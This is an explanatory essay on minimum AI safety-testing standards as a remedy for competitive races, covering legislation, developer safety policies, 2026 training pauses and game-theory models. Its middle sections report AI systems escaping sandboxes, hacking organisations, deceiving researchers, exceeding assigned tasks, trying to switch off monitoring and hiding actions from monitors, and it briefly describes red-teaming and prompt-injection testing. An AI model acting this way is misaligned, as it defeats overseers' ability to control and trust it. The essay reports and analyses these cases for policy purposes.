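# Minimum testing standards as a remedy for AI safety races

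## What is a minimum testing standard, and what is it meant to fix?

A minimum testing standard for artificial intelligence (AI), or testing floor, is a rule that sets the amount or quality of safety testing every competitor must complete before deploying a new AI system. The competitors may be companies that sell AI models or militaries that use AI systems. Careful testing takes time, so a competitor that does it can fall behind a rival that doesn't.

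In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, a 2025 opinion article, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the bill, imagines two companies developing rival models. Company A tests for six months. Company B tests for three and launches first, so A loses market share. In the next round, A cuts its testing to three months, later to two, and then to one.

Bores made up the figures, but three months is a long time in this market. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the leading closed American models are just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors, which anyone can download and run. On that estimate, a leading developer that waits three months loses most of its lead over open-weight models and falls three months behind any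 closed rival that was level with it.

That loss, the competitive penalty for caution, is the market share, time or military advantage that a competitor gives up by testing more than its rivals. The careful developer bears all of it, while much of the harm from a badly tested model would fall on other people. A race to the bottom follows when each competitor cuts its safety work because the others do or might, until all of them are less safe. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on contests between states, describes the same trap, in which actors hurry to deploy a risky technology because they know that a competitor may get the benefits of going first if they hold back.

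A minimum testing standard reduces the competitive disadvantage of testing. If a rule requires two competing companies to test for six months, neither loses ground to the other by doing so. A company that chose to test for a seventh month would still lose ground, so a minimum below what careful developers already do changes little for them.

### What testing an AI model involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gives as examples a model that lets a non-expert design and synthesize a new chemical weapon and a model that escapes human control by deception. The paper also proposes that developers assess controllability, since a model may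 behave unpredictably even when nobody is trying to misuse it.

In other tests, known as red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning as the usual methods. Testing one question at a time is no longer enough, because a model may respond properly at first and then give harmful information after a user gradually changes the context. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can miss how models behave in real use.

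Models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, need further tests. One is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The startup Gray Swan published independent results in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Such a gap is to be expected in a market without a common minimum, though differences in technical skill could also cause it.

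Testers also check the safeguards around a model, such as its refusals and the systems that monitor its behavior. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to switch the monitoring off. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A short test can therefore make a model's safeguards look stronger than a long test would, which is one reason the length of testing matters.

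Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposes two stages of testing. Developers would first run a very fast automated test that covers many risks and errs on the side of raising false alarms. Human experts would then test more thoroughly wherever it raised an alarm. But testing is never complete, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that, as Anderljung and colleagues note, nobody can try them all, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Users found, for instance, that simply asking a model to reason step by step improved its performance.

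Militaries use a process called test and evaluation to check that a system meets its requirements and works under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to make it fail. In a 2017 report, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, doubted that the usual methods for verifying software would work on deep neural networks, the technology behind most current AI (cited in Scharre 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*).

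### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Testing rules can impose four different duties on a developer. The last column of the table applies to a rule that imposes only one of these duties.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a testing plan | Write down how it will test its models and make the plan public | Choose easy tests |
| Carry out tests | Test its models for named risks | Release a model that did badly |
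| Let outsiders test | Give an independent evaluator access to its models | Release a model over the evaluator's objection |
| Pass before release | Show that the model meets a set standard | Nothing with that model until it passes |

Only the duty to pass stops a release by itself. The other duties work indirectly by giving regulators, courts, customers and journalists something to act on.

American state laws so far lean toward requiring disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's SB 53, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law aims to produce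 evidence about AI risks for later policy. That aim is sensible when regulators know less than the companies do, but it differs from making every company test to the same level.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress combines several of the duties. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, test their models for serious risks and submit to regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report any listed risk they found to be imminent. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

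The draft would also let the government block a release, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. The release would therefore go ahead unless the government persuaded a court to stop it, whereas a duty to pass would delay the release until the developer had made its case.

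Anderljung and colleagues describe what a duty to pass could look like. A developer would need a government license to widely deploy a frontier model (roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models). It would get the license by demonstrating compliance with specified safety standards, much as a drug company must properly test a medicine before selling it. They contrast this with a supervisory authority that fines developers after they break the rules. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and they worry that rules written too early would lock in poor tests. They also note that any scheme that begins at public release would miss earlier risks, because companies use new models internally before then and thieves can steal them.

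### Three ways to set a floor

The most direct way to enforce a minimum standard is domestic law, because a legislature can bind every company in its jurisdiction and courts can punish those that ignore the rule. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. One obstacle is that governments face pressure to race too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight, because it will then dominate AI. If lawmakers in rival countries hold that belief, they can compete to remove rules just as companies compete to cut tests.

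For militaries, the equivalent is an international norm. Scharre contrasts this with stock markets, where regulators use "circuit breakers" to stop all trading for a set time when prices move too fast. No trader loses by pausing, because everyone has to pause. States have no regulator above them, so they have to create any such restraint themselves, through joint declarations, codes of conduct or confidence-building measures (steps rivals take to lower the risk of a conflict neither wants). Scharre suggests that states could voluntarily show one another how they test. He concedes that they will keep some technical details to themselves, which leaves each side partly guessing about the other.

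Developers could also agree on a minimum standard among themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. This approach would not require legislation, and the companies have much of the relevant expertise. But a company can refuse to join, and agreements between rivals on when to release products can raise competition-law concerns. The standard could also be unfair to small companies. Anthropic warned in 2024 that industry-led groups may favor approaches with high compliance costs, which large companies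 can bear more easily.

### Where the idea came from

Security analysts and AI safety researchers came to support common testing standards for different reasons, although they knew each other's work. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, thank Paul Scharre for comments on their paper. Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, was worried about accidents in war. In *Killer Apps*, a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, not that the country would fall behind in AI.

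In his 2021 article, he rejects the phrase "arms race" for AI. On a standard definition, rival states in an arms race raise military spending by more than 10 percent a year, when 4 to 5 percent is usual. One estimate put US defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget, which is too little to cause double-digit growth in the whole budget. The figure is now old, but the argument about testing does not depend on it, because a state that merely believes its rival is about to field an AI system has a reason to cut its own tests short.

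Scharre's best evidence of how time pressure affects testing comes from the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the program to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. The same condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case shows that an organization with every reason to want a safe aircraft will drop tests when it is in a hurry. Scharre infers, plausibly, that military rivalry creates the same pressure. As a modest remedy, he proposed that each state improve its own testing, encourage others to do the same and look for cooperative measures.

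Defense systems already have to meet established risk thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of replacing those thresholds with vaguer terms of their own to speed up adoption. On this view, part of the minimum standard already exists, and the task is to hold AI to it.

Anderljung and colleagues base their case for standards on public safety. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is out, and models spread quickly through publication, copying or theft. These problems can arise without a race, and they would justify common standards even for a single developer, because the public bears the risk. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that self-regulation is a useful start but probably not enough, and that governments need ways to set standards, see what developers are doing,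 and enforce compliance.

Anthropic made a similar case in 2024 from inside the industry. It had already promised to deploy only models that passed its own safety tests, but it called such testing insufficient because it depended on the decisions of individual private companies. It said testing would have to apply to everyone developing frontier systems. It wanted a small set of legally required tests, and warned against tests that are easy to run but do not measure safety, as well as tests that measure it well but that only rich companies can afford. Anthropic has an interest in a common rule, which would impose on its rivals a burden it says it already bears, but its point about relying on private decisions is valid regardless.

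Bores took the argument to New York's legislature, using cybersecurity rules as his precedent. The state set security requirements for financial institutions in 2017 and for any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019. The attorney general can sue firms that don't comply, and he points out that Wall Street did not move to Delaware. The version of his AI bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that spend over $100 million to train the most capable models. It would require them to publish a safety plan, follow it, disclose serious incidents, and hold back any model that they found in their own tests to carry an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

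Those duties do not quite solve the problem of Company A and Company B. Company B could write a plan with three months of tests, follow it, find nothing alarming and still launch first. Bores leaves the content of the plans to the companies because he thinks they know their own best practices better than regulators do. He may be right, but each company still chooses how long to test, so one that chooses six months is still at a disadvantage to one that chooses three.

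## Do AI developers test less because their rivals do?

The story of Company A and Company B assumes that a developer will cut its testing because a rival has done so or might. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI, a leading developer, shortened its tests. The evidence that rivals were the reason is weaker, and much of it comes from companies' explanations of their own decisions.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

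In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter and described the tests as less thorough, with fewer resources. One current tester called the change "reckless."

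The report draws on eight sources, so it is hard to dismiss as one employee's grievance. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI cut its testing time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) links the cut to competition, as does City AM, which names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals. But the link rests mainly on timing, and OpenAI was also changing its test methods in the same period.

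When Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which came out four days after the newspaper report. The framework relies on "scalable evaluations," automated tests that OpenAI runs on every covered model before release. An internal safety group can then ask for a slower "deep dive," which may include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. Automation could shorten testing without removing any tests. A set of tests that takes 20 days by hand and one day by machine would also look like a 95 percent cut.

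More frequent releases could have a similar effect. If a company releases five small updates instead of one large model, each update needs less new testing. OpenAI's framework allows for this, since many safeguards carry over between releases and most releases may need few new ones.

Neither explanation fully clears OpenAI. The newspaper described less thorough testing, which automation would not cause. OpenAI also wanted automated tests partly because they suit "a faster cadence of model deployment." It credits the faster cadence to technical advances, but a company chooses how often to release, and its rivals' launches probably have some influence on that choice. Automation may therefore be partly a response to the race.

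A company can also hurry for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), left in 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders about safety. He complained that safety had taken a back seat to products, as Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recalls. Even a company with no competitors would like to earn revenue sooner, and it might skip tests to do so, as the V-22 program did to meet a funding deadline. A developer that cuts its tests only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that binds all of them, but one that wants revenue sooner regardless of rivals has a reason to resist the rule or do the least it allows.

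The pace of AI research may be another cause. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" because its models now contribute to its research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if a developer in that position had no close rival and tested each model for as many days as before, its testing could fail to keep up with its models' abilities.

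### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Company policies offer more direct evidence about competition, because some state what the company may do if a rival is careless. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards.

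The clause sets three conditions. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety," and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's announcement of the policy, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, presents the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers.

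OpenAI's reasoning about risk would make some sense even if the company had nothing to gain commercially. Once a careless rival releases a model, a terrorist can use it instead of OpenAI's, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. But a second poorly protected model may still add to the danger, for instance if it is more capable or easier to use, and OpenAI itself would judge whether its model does.

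If every developer adopted the same clause, two companies could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if a third company ignored safety, both could lower their safeguards to just above its level. The clause shows that OpenAI expected a rival's conduct to affect its own, but not that OpenAI has ever used it. It also concerns safeguards rather than hours of testing.

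Anthropic's original safety policy required a temporary pause in training if the company's models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic mainly argued that it faced a collective action problem, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, because if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

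This is the clearest documented case of a developer weakening a safety commitment and giving its rivals as the reason. But the explanation comes from Anthropic itself, and blaming rivals makes a company look better than saying it wanted revenue. The explanation also supports Anthropic's campaign for rules that would bind all developers.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had stated that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. In that sense the pledge had always depended on rivals, and the 2026 version made this clearer.

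Anthropic also kept testing. It gave up a promise to stop development, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for risk reports and external review. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some revisions may have been minor, but a rival deciding how long to test could hardly rely on a policy that Anthropic can rewrite so easily.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

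If competition made caution unaffordable, leading developers would not stop training or hold back finished models. In 2026 they did both.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training after its AI agents took unauthorized action on the internet (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic had earlier said that it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

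All three pauses followed incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main disclosures. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organizations. On August 5 Meta, which also delayed a Muse model in 2026, reported that Muse had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test.

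After an incident, a company has to answer to regulators, customers and the public, so stopping may hurt it less than carrying on. Company A, however, has had no accident and has to justify spending months looking for a danger that may not exist. The three pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether it could bear that delay.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because tests prompted it. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal testing. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization."

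That is a safety problem, but paying customers would notice it too, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, besides any concern for the public. A harder test would be a model that served its customers perfectly but also helped a few people build biological weapons. The company would have less to gain by waiting, because the harm would fall mostly on people who had never bought the product.

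#### What caution cost OpenAI

Even a short pause in training can give a developer time to find serious problems. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

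The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outsiders learned of the restart only on October 23. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses from a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

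In November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The delay may have cost it sales, but it did not obviously lose its place among the leading developers.

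But OpenAI kept selling its other models, and it had launched two new ones, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its rival Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer, so OpenAI had less to lose by holding back. OpenAI's recovery is therefore weak evidence that a developer could be careful alone without falling behind.

#### Anthropic's delay without an incident

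On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

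This is the best evidence that a developer can choose caution without a rule or an accident to force it. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statements. In February the company justified its new policy by the disadvantage of slowing down alone. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's October share prospectus still treated pacing AI development as a task for the whole industry. Either Anthropic had overstated how tightly competition bound it, or six weeks was short enough for it to tolerate.

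Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, but the post concedes that something in the schedule probably did move. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It had also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors." That warning describes the competitive penalty for caution but does not measure it, since companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus.

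Share prices are weak evidence of whether delaying a model for safety loses a developer customers. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a major index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy it, as Tech Trenches points out. Share prices also reflect what investors expect over many years, so a delay could lose customers this winter without affecting the price much.

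Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the safety of such a new technology, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. It also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," in a post that Tech Trenches quotes. That long a delay counts against any claim that competition rules out caution. But Anthropic was ahead, and a developer level with its rivals would have fallen behind them by waiting, so the case fits the theory that caution depends on how close the competition is.

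In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real," but he thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a risk report, but it should work less well for the length of internal tests, which recruits and customers cannot easily compare.

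Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much caution one developer will take alone. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, but Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. If so, these pressures have kept Anthropic's wait to less than a quarter of the one it thinks everyone should adopt. Anthropic could also simply be starting with a short wait, since Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may grow. The rule also limits how Anthropic uses a model and does not require any testing during the wait.

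### What data would settle the question

No public data series records how many hours developers spend testing each model. Comparisons such as Gray Swan's show how well finished models resist attack, but that is not a reliable measure of how long they were tested. Staff can describe what they see, but their accounts may be incomplete. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed," and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

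The most useful evidence would be a log for each model, recording when testers received the final version, the staff hours and computing time they used, and the planned and actual release dates. It should also list the tests the company planned and then dropped. Investigators could show that the V-22 program had cut corners because they could count the planned tests it had skipped. A similar count for an AI model would help distinguish a company that had automated its tests from one that had skipped them.

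With logs from several companies, researchers could check whether testing shrinks after a rival launches a model. Surprise launches would be especially informative, because a developer could not have planned its testing around them. If testing shrank just as much when no rival was about to launch, the desire for revenue or the pace of research would better explain the cuts. Internal messages about why a release date moved would also help, since people wrote them before the company had to defend its decision in public.

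Anthropic's current delay could be a small test of this kind. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if safety work is not far enough along by January. If a rival released a stronger model before then, Anthropic would have to choose between finishing the work and starting on time. Outsiders would see only the choice Anthropic announced. METR, which has reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, might be able to find out whether the work was finished.

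## How would a floor change a developer's incentives?

If developers cut their tests because their rivals might do the same, a floor can make the penalty for skipping tests larger than the gain. It can also reassure each developer that its rivals are testing too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, gives a rough idea of how large the penalty has to be and when a floor could do harm.

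### A worked example

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100 (the numbers are illustrative). If both test their models, or both skip testing, they split the market equally. If only one skips, it launches first and takes 80, leaving 20 for the other. Testing costs 5. Skipping costs a company an expected 10 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. The company ignores any additional harm to other people.

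| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 45, B earns 45 | A earns 15, B earns 70 |
| **A skips** | A earns 70, B earns 15 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Company A earns more by skipping tests, whether or not Company B tests. If B tests, A earns 70 by skipping and 45 by testing. If B skips, A earns 40 by skipping and 15 by testing. Game theorists say that skipping "dominates" testing. B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 45 if both had tested.

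In either case A gains 25 by skipping: 30 in extra sales and 5 in saved testing costs, minus the expected loss of 10. An expected fine above 25 would therefore make testing the better choice, whatever B does. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the regulator catches half of the companies that skip, the fine has to exceed 50. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 250, which is more than the whole market is worth. Heavier fines can't make up for a regulator that rarely catches anyone, because no company could pay them.

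Liability could have the same effect as a fine. If courts made A pay for more of the harm it caused, so that its expected loss from skipping tests rose from 10 to more than 35, A would test. A requirement to pass tests before release instead removes the head start that made skipping them attractive.

Each company in the example gains 5 from a rule that makes both test, so both should support it. But if testing cost 20, each would earn 30 if both tested and 40 if both skipped it, so both would oppose the rule. The public might still be better off with the rule if the harm to outsiders were large enough. So industry opposition to a floor is poor evidence that it would do more harm than good.

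### How far a rival can undercut

In the example, the companies are equal and each simply chooses whether to test. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for degrees of safety and unequal competitors. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its ability to build the AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as planned. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of zero.

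Success is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to the losers depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins. At 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much as the team's own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose total safety, the runner-up could win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. The leader would have to cut its safety in response, and then the runner-up would cut again, and so on.

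The undercutting stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. To win from there, the runner-up would have to drop below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting further. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. In general, the leader's safety is d/e, where d is its lead and e is enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

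In the model, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is longer and fewer when there is more enmity between the teams. If the two best teams are level, the winner takes none. Real companies would not go that far, but the pattern fits Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model while it was ahead.

#### Adding a floor to the model

The extension below adds a minimum safety level, which Armstrong and colleagues did not model. It keeps their payoffs, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) writes out as equations.

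Suppose a rule forbids every team to go below a safety level m. The runner-up then can't beat a leader whose safety is d + m or less, because even at the legal minimum the runner-up's score would be no higher than the leader's. The leader can also choose a safety level of d/e without being undercut, because at that level the runner-up does not want to undercut it. The leader will pick the larger of d + m and d/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

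With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a floor makes a difference only if it is above 0.2, because the runner-up would not drop below that level even without a floor. The leader's safety without a floor is 0.4. A floor of 0.1 changes nothing, since it would protect the leader only up to a safety level of 0.3. A floor of 0.3 raises the leader's safety to 0.5.

A floor of 0.3 changes the behavior of a leader already at 0.4 because the leader was holding its safety down in case the runner-up undercut it, and the floor limits how low the runner-up can go. A minimum below a careful developer's own standard can therefore make that developer more careful, provided the minimum is higher than the level its closest rival would otherwise drop to.

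Both teams gain from the floor of 0.3. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the runner-up's rises from 0.2 to 0.25 because it too prefers a safer winner. Floors matter most between bitter rivals. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety without a floor is only 0.2, and even a very low floor raises it, since the runner-up would take any chance of winning. When the teams are evenly matched, the winner's safety equals whatever minimum the government sets.

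These results depend on the paper's assumption that the teams start safe and cut their safety step by step. Teams that started with fewer precautions could settle at a safety level below 0.4, and then even a floor of 0.1 might help.

Bova and colleagues use the same model to study a different remedy, the windfall clause, in which companies promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits they make from AI. This makes losing the race less painful. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the companies regard these donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By their formula, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. That is better than the floor of 0.3 achieves, and nobody has to inspect tests. But the other companies would have to trust the winner to pay after it had become extremely rich, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a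 company might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

#### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, having more teams makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities tends to increase the danger.

With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give two teams a zero probability of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own. The probability is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if every team knows all capabilities. With five teams, the probabilities are 60, 67 and 67 percent. But adding teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams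 take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

Publishing test reports to show compliance could add to the pressure that the floor should relieve. If a report describes what an unreleased model can do, rivals can learn from it how close they are. An evaluator could avoid this by publishing only whether the company had completed the required tests. The concern is smaller for models already on sale, since rivals can try those themselves.

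### When sanctions help and when they do harm

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more safety is always better for the teams as a group. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask in *To regulate or not* whether there can be too much safety. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best strategy.

Two developers race through a series of rounds toward a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions in each round and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe developer skips that expense and moves faster, at a speed of 1.5 in the main example, but risks a setback or disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

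In a short race, the prize matters far more than any earnings along the way. The table shows each developer's payoff in that case, calculated from Han and colleagues' formulas with the small sums left out. Payoffs are averages per round, and each developer gets 1 when both are safe.

| Risk of disaster if unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe: its payoff | One unsafe: the safe rival's payoff |
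|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |

At a risk of 60 percent, the developers are in the same trap as the two companies in the market worth 100. Each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.6 instead of the 1 they would each get if both were safe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. At a speed of 1.5, it covers risks from 33 to 78 percent. Rules that push developers toward safety make them better off in this zone.

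When the chance of disaster is 90 percent, safe behavior spreads by itself, so regulation adds little. Han and colleagues call this the compliance zone. When the chance is 20 percent, in the innovation zone, two unsafe developers each get a payoff of 1.2 because the extra speed is worth more than the risk. A sanction that forced both to be safe would cut each payoff to 1.

The zones depend on s, the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. The dilemma zone starts at a risk of 1 − 1/s, where two unsafe developers do as well as two safe ones. It ends at a risk of 1 − 1/(3s), where a developer equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does as well by developing safely as unsafely. If skipping precautions doubled a developer's speed, the dilemma zone would run from a risk of 50 percent to 83 percent.

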